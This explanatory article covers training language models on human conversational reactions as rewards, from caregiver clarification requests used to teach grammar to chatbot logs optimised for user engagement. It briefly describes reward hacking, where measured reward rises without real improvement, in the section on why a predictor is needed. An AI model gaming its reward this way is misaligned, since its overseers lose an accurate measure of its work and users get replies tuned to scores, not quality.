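# Human Conversational Responses as a Reward Signal for Fine-Tuning Language Models

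## How a reply becomes a reward

Human conversational responses can serve as a training signal for language models. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. When a person answers, asks "what?" or stops talking, that reaction shows whether the previous utterance worked. Researchers take such reactions from recorded conversations, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that the second model predicts better reactions to its utterances. The method is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that doesn't require people to grade the model's outputs. Child language researchers use it to test whether a caregiver's "huh?" carries enough information to teach grammar. Chatbot companies use reactions in a similar way to find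 replies that keep users in the conversation.

In the lecture *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi gives an example of the kind of reply a reward could be built from. A child says "Need some milk", leaving out the subject. The caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". The "Hm?" is a clarification request, a reply that signals a failure to understand. It does not identify the mistake, and the caregiver might have said the same thing after a mumbled word. But if caregivers say "Hm?" more often after ungrammatical utterances than after grammatical ones, the reply is weak negative evidence, meaning information that an utterance was not acceptable in the language.

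### The pipeline

Nikolaus and Fourtassi built the caregiver version of the method in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*. It made a small model's utterances more grammatical but did not improve its scores on grammar benchmarks. A follow-up, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026), describes the settings in enough detail to follow the whole procedure.

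Liu and colleagues first pretrain a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in caregivers' speech. The model has two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. The speech comes from CHILDES, a large public archive of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. The researchers exclude the children's utterances and train separate models on 0.1, 1 and 10 million words. Because these models are trained only on caregivers' speech, they also serve as baselines for the later comparisons.

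At the labelling stage, the researchers pair each child's utterance with the caregiver response that immediately followed, and software labels the response. A classifier from earlier work, trained on hand-annotated replies, identifies clarification requests. A simpler algorithm identifies acknowledgments by looking for words such as "okay" and "yeah" and for partial repetitions of what the child said. Clarification requests and acknowledgments are the two kinds of communicative feedback, meaning reactions that show whether the listener understood.

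The reward model then turns an utterance into a single number. Liu and colleagues start from a small pretrained text model, add one linear layer, and train it to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label. If the label is 1 or 0, the output that minimises squared error is the proportion of similar utterances that drew the reaction, so the number works as an estimated probability. The input is the child's utterance alone. It excludes the reply, because that is what the model has to predict. It also excludes the preceding conversation, so a fragment like "on the table" gets the same score whether or not someone had just asked where the cup was. The researchers keep the version with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data and freeze it.

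The language model then receives the first one or two tokens of a random caregiver utterance and completes the sentence. The reward model scores the result, and the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring utterances become more probable. This process repeats with fresh samples for at most 6,000 steps at a batch size of 1,024. One run takes about six hours on a single graphics processor.

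### Why a predictor is needed

A predictor estimates how a caregiver would react to the model's sentence, because the actual reaction usually can't be looked up. The archive records how people responded to things that children said, and a language model that samples freely will mostly produce sentences that no child in the archive uttered. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) face the same problem with chatbot logs in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. The future human turns are available when they build the training labels, but not when the bot has to choose what to say next.

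Hiring live listeners would close the gap in principle, but the scale makes it impractical. Each run produces about six million utterances (1,024 per step for 6,000 steps), and Liu and colleagues repeat the run for several feedback types, data sizes and random seeds.

The drawback is that the reward model is trained on one population of utterances but has to score another. This difference, called distribution shift, widens as fine-tuning changes the language model's outputs. It also leaves room for reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to represent. Projects with annotators available can reduce this problem by collecting labels on new outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this during fine-tuning and retrained the reward model on the new labels, which helped on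 summarisation but made little difference on simpler style tasks. A study built on an archive cannot do this, because the caregivers in it cannot respond to new outputs.

### Whether a reply came, and what kind of reply

Work on conversational rewards uses two sorts of label that are easy to run together.

One method records only whether the user replied. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) uses logs from Chai, an app on which people chat with invented characters. The paper labels a chatbot response as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, any response the user replied to counts as engaging, so only the last response of a conversation is labeled as not engaging. Pang and colleagues apply the K = 1 rule, which they call "replied", to logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put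 online.

The other kind of label is based on the type of reply. In the caregiver studies, every training example contains a response, and the label depends on whether that response was, for example, a clarification request.

A rule that rewards any reply and a rule that penalizes clarification requests can score the same exchange in opposite ways. Suppose a chatbot produces a garbled sentence and the user types "what?". The sentence succeeds under the first rule because the user replied, but fails under the second because the reply asked for clarification. So a finding about one label does not carry over to the other, even though both count as learning from how people respond. Chatbot work does not rely only on whether the user replies, and caregiver work only on the kind of reply. Pang and colleagues, for example, also try chatbot labels based on the length, sentiment and emotion of the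 user's next message.

### The contrast with standard RLHF

In the usual form of RLHF, people are paid to compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Fine-tuning on conversational responses keeps the third step, but the reward model's training data come from people's replies instead of paid comparisons.

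Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of the same text and asked for the best one. They chose comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Many later projects use pairs, and the reward model then learns from the loss that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) sets out:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the annotator preferred, y₂ the other answer, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss.

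An annotator who compares two answers to the same prompt holds the circumstances fixed. In a recorded conversation, the speaker said only one thing at each moment, and the partner reacted to that. If a parent replied "huh?" to a child, we can't tell whether a better-formed sentence would have got the same reply, since the parent may have been distracted or the kitchen noisy. A reward model that learns from replies has to average out such circumstances over many examples.

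Replies do provide many training examples. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for their style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, while Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations, all already labelled. Irvine and colleagues say they avoided hiring contractors to rank responses partly because it is slow and expensive. Paid judgments are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

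Annotators also follow instructions about what makes an answer good, while parents and app users are just taking part in a conversation, and collecting more data doesn't remove this difference. Whether the reactions of parents and users reflect grammar or quality is an empirical question.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token. Training it to maximise the expected score and nothing else tends to wreck it. Ziegler and colleagues expected that unconstrained training on one of their rewards, a classifier for positive sentiment, would lead to incoherent text. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

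objective = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, ρ)

The first term is the average score of the utterances y that the policy π produces. In the second, ρ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far π's output distribution has moved from ρ's. For a single sampled utterance the adjusted reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

If fine-tuning has made an utterance twice as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the utterance's score falls by about 0.07. If the utterance has become half as probable, its score rises by the same amount.

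Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty term. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and preserves coherence, which their labelers were not asked to judge. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful, which is directly relevant to the distribution shift described above. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that the penalty almost always means giving up some reward, and β sets how much extra reward justifies a given distance from the starting model.

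With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance in some experiments and adjusted β at each update, raising it by up to 2% when the policy was too far away and lowering it by up to 2% when it was too close. Liu and colleagues also use an adaptive penalty, with a target KL of 6.

### From one score to many tokens

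The reward model scores finished utterances, but the policy chooses individual tokens, so the reward must be assigned to tokens. The KL penalty divides naturally among them, since the log-probability of an utterance is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, but the score does not. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the score is assigned only to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the utterance as finished. Each earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty.

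PPO then estimates whether each token led to a better result than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, which Lambert describes as an additional copy of the model that predicts, at each point in the utterance, the total reward still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction, so it is positive when the result was better than expected and negative when it was worse. Some newer algorithms drop the value function. GRPO, a close relative of PPO, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

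### One update, with numbers

Suppose the prompt is the single token "i" and the policy completes it as "i need some milk", followed by the EOS token. The reward model estimates a 0.9 probability that a caregiver would respond without a clarification request. This is the first round, so the policy is still identical to the starting model and the KL penalty is zero. The tokens "need", "some" and "milk" each receive a reward of 0, and the EOS token receives 0.9.

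After "i", the value function predicted 0.5, the average reward for sentences that begin this way, so the advantage of "need" is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Later tokens can get less credit. If the prediction has risen to 0.8 after "i need some", the advantage of "milk" is only 0.1.

Say the policy gave "need" a probability of 0.10 at the time of sampling. PPO now raises it, and because sampling is expensive, it makes several passes over the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method to make those repeated passes safe, since without a restraint they often led to destructively large changes. Their restraint works on the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability at sampling time. For each token, PPO maximises

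min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a typical setting, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For "need" this gives:

| Current probability of "need" | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Term that counts | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | push up |
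| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | push up |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | push up |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | none |

Once the token's probability reaches 0.12, the term that counts stays at 0.48 however much higher the probability goes. Its gradient is then zero, so this token no longer contributes to an increase.

If the policy had also sampled "i needing milk" and the score was 0.3, the advantage of "needing" would be −0.2, and PPO would lower the token's probability until the ratio reached 0.8. Clipping removes only the incentive to move further in the direction the advantage favors. The minimum in the formula lets PPO correct a change in the wrong direction. For example, if "needing" has become 1.3 times as likely, the unclipped term is −0.26 and the clipped term is −0.24. PPO takes the lower, unclipped value, which still has a slope, so it continues to reduce the token's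 probability.

Clipping is a softer limit than it may seem, because it limits the incentive to move the ratio but doesn't stop the ratio from moving (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). All tokens share the same weights, so an update for another sentence can still push the probability of "need" past 0.12. Clipping nevertheless worked well in its inventors' tests. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

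Clipping does not limit the total change over a whole run, because each new batch resets the comparison. If the probability of "need" rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in the first round, the next ceiling is 0.144, and ten rounds at the limit would take it to about 0.62. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative change because it always compares the policy with the original model. At 0.62, with β = 0.1, it would subtract about 0.18 from the token's reward in every utterance that contains it at that point. The advantage also shrinks towards zero as the value function adjusts, because once most sentences that begin with "i" score 0.9, that score is no longer above average. Some implementations also compare advantages within the batch. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation before it computes the loss.

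### Best-of-N selection

A reward model can also improve a chatbot's output without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N candidate replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues use this method, usually with N = 4, and present it as a quick first step towards PPO. Pang and colleagues generate 20 candidates and call the procedure sample-and-rerank. Unlike the reward model in the caregiver study, both of their reward models take the preceding conversation as input along with the candidate reply.

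Selection can only pick from replies the model already produces. If one reply in ten is of the wanted kind, a set of 4 independent samples contains at least one such reply about 34% of the time, and a set of 20 about 88%. A reply that the model almost never produces is unlikely to appear at any practical N. PPO is less limited, because a small rise in a rare reply's probability makes it appear more often in the next batch, where its probability can rise again.

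Best-of-N selection also multiplies the compute needed for every reply for as long as the chatbot runs, whereas PPO adds compute only during training. Irvine and colleagues found that conversations were longer with more candidates, but that an artificial one-second delay shortened them by about 3%, and they stayed with four candidates as a compromise.

Best-of-N selection may suit a company that wants better replies quickly. It can't help answer whether feedback can teach children grammar, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. An experiment on that question has to change the learner, so the caregiver studies use PPO, which updates the weights.

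## The case for learning from caregivers' replies

Caregivers rarely tell children that a sentence was ungrammatical, but they ask "what?" slightly more often after an ungrammatical sentence than after a grammatical one. The case for training on their replies rests on that small difference. If a learner can detect and use it, the learner can get information about grammar from ordinary conversation, even when caregivers aren't trying to teach it.

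### The dispute over negative evidence

A child who says "She falled over" has learned the past-tense rule and applied it too widely. Hearing adults say "fell" does not easily correct the error, because some verbs have two acceptable past forms ("dreamed" and "dreamt"), and the child could assume "fall" does too. Either someone lets the child know that "falled" is wrong, or the child needs an internal mechanism for dropping it.

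In 1967, E. Mark Gold put the problem in mathematical form by comparing a learner who sees only acceptable sentences with one who can also ask an infallible informant whether a string belongs to the language. The second learner can identify many classes of languages that the first cannot. So it matters a lot whether children have anything like an informant.

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied the conversations of three children and reported in 1970 that mothers' approval and disapproval did not depend on whether a child's sentence was well-formed. Judging by whether their replies made sense, adults also understood well-formed sentences no better than ill-formed ones. Researchers who think that much of grammar is innate have cited the result ever since.

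Later studies agreed with Brown and Hanlon about explicit correction but not about subtler reactions. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman found in 1984 that adults were more likely to repeat a child's ill-formed sentences than well-formed ones. Other researchers then studied repetitions and clarification questions after a wider range of sentences than Brown and Hanlon had considered. Such patterns are called "noisy feedback" because they occur at different rates after well-formed and ill-formed sentences, but a single instance doesn't show which kind of sentence the child said.

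Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, objected that nobody had explained how a child could use noisy feedback. He calculated that it would be too weak, because a child would have to say exactly the same sentence at least 85 times to be fairly sure it was ungrammatical. Marcus added that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages, so it is unlikely to be necessary for learning a language.

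*Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2023) describes how a child could learn from caregivers' replies. Children and caregivers constantly try to understand each other, and their replies show whether they have succeeded. A child who wants to be understood will repeat what worked and revise or avoid what didn't. This is basically reinforcement learning, and it works even if the caregiver never thinks about grammar.

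### What caregivers do in recorded conversations

This account holds only if caregivers' reactions depend on how well the child spoke and children are sensitive to the difference. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022), in *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, tested both conditions on intelligible speech, which develops before grammar. Children first cry and laugh, then babble, then produce words that others can make out, and only later form grammatical sentences. A caregiver who doesn't know what the child meant can't correct the utterance, but can still answer it promptly, ignore it or ask "what?".

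The researchers extracted 367,774 three-part sequences from 1,787 English transcripts of 326 children aged 10 to 48 months. Each contains a child's utterance, the caregiver's response or lack of one, and the child's next utterance. In one, the child babbles, the caregiver asks "what?", and the child says "put in there please". The caregiver's speech counted as a response only if it came within one second, but a two-second limit led to the same conclusions.

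Caregivers' response rate was 13 percentage points higher for speech-like sounds than for other vocalisations. Warlaumont and colleagues had found a gap of 6.5 points in an earlier study with the same measure. Among speech-like sounds, caregivers responded more often to the intelligible ones. The odds of a clarification request, however, were about a third as high after an intelligible utterance as after an unintelligible one, and the difference held across the whole age range.

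Children were also more likely to follow one intelligible utterance with another if the caregiver had responded in time. When the caregiver asked for clarification, the odds that the child's speech was intelligible were about 1.5 times as high after the request as before it.

Part of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. Caregivers ask for clarification after children's worse utterances, and the utterance after an unusually bad one tends to be better whatever anyone says in between. Nikolaus and colleagues found a smaller change after other responses, but those exchanges began with more intelligible speech and had less room to improve, so the comparison doesn't fully remove the problem. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since a noisy recording can make an utterance unintelligible to the transcriber but not to the parent in the room. The researchers checked several examples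 by hand and judged that in most cases the parent would not have understood either.

*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023), a later study by the same researchers, found that caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances and more likely to ask for clarification of ungrammatical ones. Children's speech was also more grammatical directly after a negative signal. The difference in caregivers' replies contradicts Brown and Hanlon's finding that adults understood grammatical and ungrammatical sentences equally well. Sample size may account for much of the disagreement, because a difference of a few percentage points is easy to miss in a small set of transcripts.

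Neither corpus study can establish that the feedback leads to lasting learning, because both measure only the child's next utterance, not what the child retains a month later. Over months, a child also hears a great deal of ordinary speech and gets every kind of feedback at once. Liu and colleagues point out that separating these influences in real children is difficult and raises ethical problems, because it would mean controlling how parents respond for as long as a child takes to learn a language.

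### The experiment with clarification requests

Researchers can give a language model feedback or withhold it. Nikolaus and Fourtassi did this in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (preprint 2025; *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, 2026). They compared models trained only on caregivers' speech with the same models after extra training on a caregiver-like reward. Both versions had the same linguistic input, so differences between them come from the extra training.

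The reward model's training data consist of 475,237 child utterances from 1,128 children, each with the caregiver's response. A classifier identified which responses were clarification requests with 92% accuracy. In a sample where 15% of responses are requests, a program that never reported a request would be right 85% of the time. If the classifier's errors are equally common after good and bad sentences, they make the measured difference in how often requests follow each kind of sentence smaller than the real one.

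As in the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, the learner was a two-layer GPT-2 with 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of pretraining, and fine-tuning ran for up to 6,000 PPO steps. The reward was 0 for utterances likely to draw a clarification request and 1 otherwise, with added terms discouraging very short or unfinished utterances. The model received no grammaticality labels, so it could learn only which sentences a caregiver would probably accept without asking for clarification.

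The researchers then sampled 10,000 utterances and graded them with two automatic tools. This kind of speech is harder to grade than written sentences because much of it is fragments, and the group had built a classifier for the purpose. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, had three annotators label 4,200 utterances by children aged two to five as grammatical, ungrammatical or ambiguous. On the files they labelled without discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best classifiers trained on these labels came close to that level.

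The annotators could read the conversation before a child's utterance but were told to ignore what came after it, so that a caregiver's "what?" would not influence their judgment. Otherwise, the grades would partly reflect caregivers' reactions and could not serve as an independent check on what those reactions teach. As a further check, the group ran the classifier on a much larger set, which Fourtassi puts at 276,200 utterances from 321 children. The share of grammatical utterances rose steadily with age, as expected.

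The fine-tuned models produced more grammatical utterances than the models that had learned from input alone, except when pretraining used 0.1 million words. Nikolaus and Fourtassi also showed that other kinds of feedback could in principle raise the benchmark scores, which clarification requests had not improved.

Liu and colleagues have since repeated the production result and measured the size of the effect. With a reward for avoiding clarification requests, the probability that an utterance was grammatical rose by 5.0 percentage points for models pretrained on 1 million words and by 3.1 points for those pretrained on 10 million. These estimates control for utterance length and the rate of made-up words. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same procedure with rewards for warm or on-topic replies made the models less grammatical.

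The exception at the smallest size makes sense because reinforcement learning raises the probability of sentences that the model already produces now and then, so the model has to produce some good ones first. Liu and colleagues found that their models pretrained on 0.1 million words generated many non-words, scored low on grammaticality and varied a lot from run to run. The effects became consistent from 1 million words onward. On this evidence, feedback adds to what a learner has picked up by listening but can't replace it.

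### How much one reply reveals

In the recorded conversations, a clarification request followed 18.3% of ungrammatical utterances and 13.6% of grammatical ones. Many requests therefore have nothing to do with grammar. "Let's go srough this once again" is grammatical under the scheme of Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, but a caregiver could easily reply "what?".

With a reward of 0 for a request and 1 for any other response, the average rewards are:

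grammatical utterances: 1 − 0.136 = 0.864

ungrammatical utterances: 1 − 0.183 = 0.817

difference: 0.047

A better reward model can't widen this gap. A perfect predictor would give each utterance its true probability of passing without a request, and within each group those probabilities average out to the group's rate. The predictor might separate a garbled utterance sharply from a clear one, but its average scores for grammatical and ungrammatical utterances would still differ by only 0.047.

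These percentages also depend on what counts as a request. The 2022 study by Nikolaus and colleagues found only 2,235 clarification requests, well under 1% of its sequences. It used an older tagger and counted just two types of speech act, requests to repeat and prompts such as "hmm?". Its sequences also included all cases where the caregiver did not respond in time. The newer classifier probably catches a wider range of replies, which gives a reward model far more positive examples to learn from.

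How much should one request change a listener's mind about a sentence? That depends on how common errors are to begin with. Of the 4,200 utterances that Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues annotated, 1,333 were ungrammatical and 2,219 grammatical, and the rest were ambiguous. If we leave out the ambiguous ones, the error rate is 37.5%. Taking this as the starting probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(ungrammatical | request) = (0.375 × 0.183) / (0.375 × 0.183 + 0.625 × 0.136) ≈ 0.447

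So the request raises the probability of an error from 37.5% to about 45%, and the sentence is still more likely to be grammatical than not. A response without a request moves the probability even less. The pattern is similar for other assumed error rates:

| Assumed error rate | After a clarification request | After any other response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| 37.5% | 44.7% | 36.2% |
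| 50% | 57.4% | 48.6% |

On these figures, Marcus's objection looks even stronger than it did in 1993. A child who repeated one ungrammatical sentence and updated after every response, treating the responses as independent, would need about 400 repetitions on average to go from 37.5% to 95% certainty that the sentence was an error. No child is going to say "Need some milk" that many times to find out whether the sentence needs a subject. The number is so high because each request multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.35, while every other response multiplies them by about 0.95. More than four out of five responses are not requests, so the two effects nearly cancel.

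### Why many weak signals can still teach

Marcus's calculation applies to a learner who judges each sentence separately, but a child or a language model can also learn from what sentences have in common. "Need some milk", "Going there" and "Is hot?" all lack a subject, so the responses to all three bear on whether English sentences need one. The table shows the effect of accumulating examples, assuming that the average request rates apply and that responses are independent. The last column is the difference in request rates divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

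| Utterances of each kind | Expected requests, grammatical | Expected requests, ungrammatical | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 136 | 183 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,360 | 1,830 | 9.1 |

The difference cannot be distinguished from noise with a hundred utterances of each kind, but it is fairly clear with a thousand and unmistakable with ten thousand. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had 475,237 utterances in all.

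Pooling works best when the same errors recur, as they do in child speech. In the annotations by Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, four kinds of error make up nearly two thirds of the total: problems with determiners such as "a" and "the" (18.8%), missing subjects (17.7%), missing verbs (14.7%) and problems with auxiliary verbs (11.4%). Wrong plurals such as "mans" account for less than 1%, so a reward model would be trained on few examples of them.

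Pooling replies also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an utterance caused the reaction. A single "Hm?" after "Need some milk" could be a response to the missing subject, the word "milk" or noise from a passing lorry. Across thousands of exchanges in which the subject is missing, the other words and the background noise vary. If sentences without subjects draw more requests for clarification than otherwise similar sentences with them, a reward model can learn the pattern without anyone marking the error.

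This only works for errors that make a request more likely. The difference of 4.7 percentage points is an average over all kinds of error and may hide large variation. A missing verb can make a sentence hard to understand, whereas "He want cake" is clear. If caregivers respond to such sentences with requests no more often than they do to correct ones, the error can't be detected from their requests, however much data is collected.

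The reward model averages over caregivers' reactions before the language model receives any reward. A single reaction would give a reward of either 0 or 1. At a request rate of about 15%, such rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.36, more than seven times the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that the learner needs to detect. The reward model replaces each 0 or 1 with an estimate, so an average ungrammatical sentence would score about 0.82 every time and an average grammatical one about 0.86. This removes most of the noise, although the gap remains as small as before.

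Reinforcement learning can then amplify the gap. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each utterance by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that all grammatical utterances score 0.864, all ungrammatical ones score 0.817, and β is 0.1. The odds that an utterance is grammatical then rise by a factor of exp(0.47), or about 1.6. A model that started at 60% grammatical would end at about 71%, or about 79% if β were 0.05. Real rewards vary within each group and β often changes during training, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a difference of 0.047 could visibly change what a model generates.

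The same multiplication applies to everything else that affects the predicted reaction. If a rare word changes the chance of a clarification request by more than 0.047, the policy gains more by avoiding rare words than by fixing its grammar. Clarification requests did improve grammar in the experiment, so these other factors did not overwhelm the grammatical part of the signal. But they still competed with it, and we can't predict from the size of the gap alone which will influence the policy more.

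### From the model back to the child

The experiment answers the first of Marcus's objections better than the second. It shows that noisy feedback contains enough information to change how a learner speaks, at least after a reward model has pooled it. But that reward model was trained on data from 1,128 children, and a real child has only the replies of the people around them. The data average about 420 utterances per child, which at the rates above would be too few to establish the difference for any one family. The recordings capture only a small part of what a child says, so a child's own experience may well be enough, but the experiment doesn't test this.

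Averaging over families also hides differences between them. The reward model could succeed even if some caregivers hardly ever asked for clarification, or asked as often after grammatical sentences as after ungrammatical ones. Marcus's point about feedback that doesn't reach all children would then still stand. Nikolaus and colleagues argue that signals of understanding are a better candidate for a universal mechanism than correction is, because people need them for any conversation and researchers have observed them in a variety of cultures. Every child therefore plausibly hears clarification requests, but the corpus studies here covered only English, so they don't show whether requests follow grammatical errors more often everywhere.

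The model worked from text, so unlike a child, it didn't have to distinguish misunderstandings caused by its pronunciation or by a word that didn't fit what both people were looking at. Liu and colleagues note that this may make learning from feedback look easier than it is. But transcripts also leave out a caregiver's tone, gaze and facial expression, which a child can use. If a caregiver looks puzzled but doesn't say "what?", the child's sentence counts as a success in the training data, although a child who sees the look may well try the sentence again.

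## The case for rewarding whether chatbot users reply, and its critics

A caregiver usually stays in the conversation whatever the child says, but a chatbot user can close the app at any moment, so each further message can be read as a sign of approval. Irvine and colleagues start from this assumption. They reason that users who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk for longer and be more likely to come back another day.

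The label is also easy to collect, because every response either gets a reply or doesn't. Explicit ratings are scarce and often uninformative. Chai asked its users to rate about 5% of responses on a four-star scale, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Predicting ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding perfect ones.

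What the label needs to predict depends on the chatbot's purpose. If the chatbot is for entertainment, the goal may simply be time spent talking, and the label only has to predict lasting engagement. Irvine and colleagues come close to this view when they call engagement and entertainment the critical property of a social chatbot. It is a much stronger claim that a reply shows the response was good, meaning sensible, friendly or enjoyable, and longer conversations alone can't establish it.

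### Sentiment, laughter and votes

Before Chai, researchers had derived rewards from other user reactions. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses. From these logs they calculated rewards based on the sentiment of the user's messages, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, measured by counting the user's "ha"s. The interface also had buttons for voting a response up or down.

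The researchers trained a separate bot on each reward using a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that each possible next word will bring. Training used only the stored conversations, with a KL penalty to keep the bots' language realistic. Paid workers then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35.

The bot that learned from user sentiment had the highest total, 15.4, followed by the bots that learned from conversation length (13.6) and manual votes (13.0). The researchers blamed the weak result for votes on sparse data, because users seldom pressed the buttons even though the instructions told them to. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points on each side, so the lead of sentiment over votes is uncertain, and the ranking of conversation length above votes means very little.

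The follow-up weakened the case against votes and raised a problem for conversation length. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had about three times as much data. This time the bot trained on votes scored 14.5 and the one trained on user sentiment 14.4. The researchers also checked which automatic signals were higher for responses that users had voted up, so that they could train on those signals. In this data, conversation length was not one of them.

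None of the rewards clearly made the bots better to talk to. The starting model, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 16.0 in the 2020 ratings. The best retrained bot, which was rewarded for not repeating itself, scored 15.5. Jaques and colleagues found more repetition in the retrained bots than in the starting model and suspected that the small dataset had pushed them towards a narrow range of conversations.

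### Chai's tests on its own users

Irvine and colleagues had far more data and could observe what users did next. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or to one whose reward model picked the best of four candidate replies. They mainly measured the average number of messages a user sent per session, usually over the next twelve hours.

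A reward model trained on 12 million rows with the label "the user replied at all" (K = 1) increased that average by 50.9%, with a margin of 1.7 points. Each row was one chatbot response together with the conversation before it, and every tenfold increase in rows added about 11 percentage points. Part of the gain came from a separate change, in which the researchers began showing the reward model the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of just the last three exchanges. Requiring two further messages (K = 2) worked better than requiring one, but the preprint gives the size of that improvement only as an unfilled placeholder, "X%".

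An effect of 51% is large, but the outcome, conversation length, is almost the same thing as the training label, which is whether the user replies. If a reward model can predict which replies people will answer, and the chatbot sends those replies, conversations should get longer. The result shows that the predictions were good enough to work on live users when the system chose among four candidates, but it doesn't show why the users kept writing.

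Chai also tested a label based on the app's retry button, which makes the chatbot generate a different response to the same message. A reward model trained on the same 12 million rows to predict that users would not press the button lengthened conversations by 20.6%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained to predict continuation. Continuation was the better target if judged on conversation length alone.

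The comparison gave a different result over a month. Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with either no reward model or one of three reward models, and each group kept its assigned chatbot for thirty days. The percentages below are relative to the group with no reward model. For example, if 10% of that group were still using the app on day 30, a 30% improvement would mean that 13% of another group were.

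| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Here "continues" apparently meant that the user sent at least two more messages, the setting that had worked best in the earlier tests. The length figures cannot be compared with the 50.9% because the users, the period and the reward models were different.

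### Why the longest conversations didn't bring the most users back

Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but the lowest retention of the three. If the margins are standard errors, the 12.6-point retention gap between "continues" and "doesn't retry" is about twice its uncertainty. This is decent evidence, but it comes from a single experiment. The 5.6-point advantage of "both" over "doesn't retry" could be noise.

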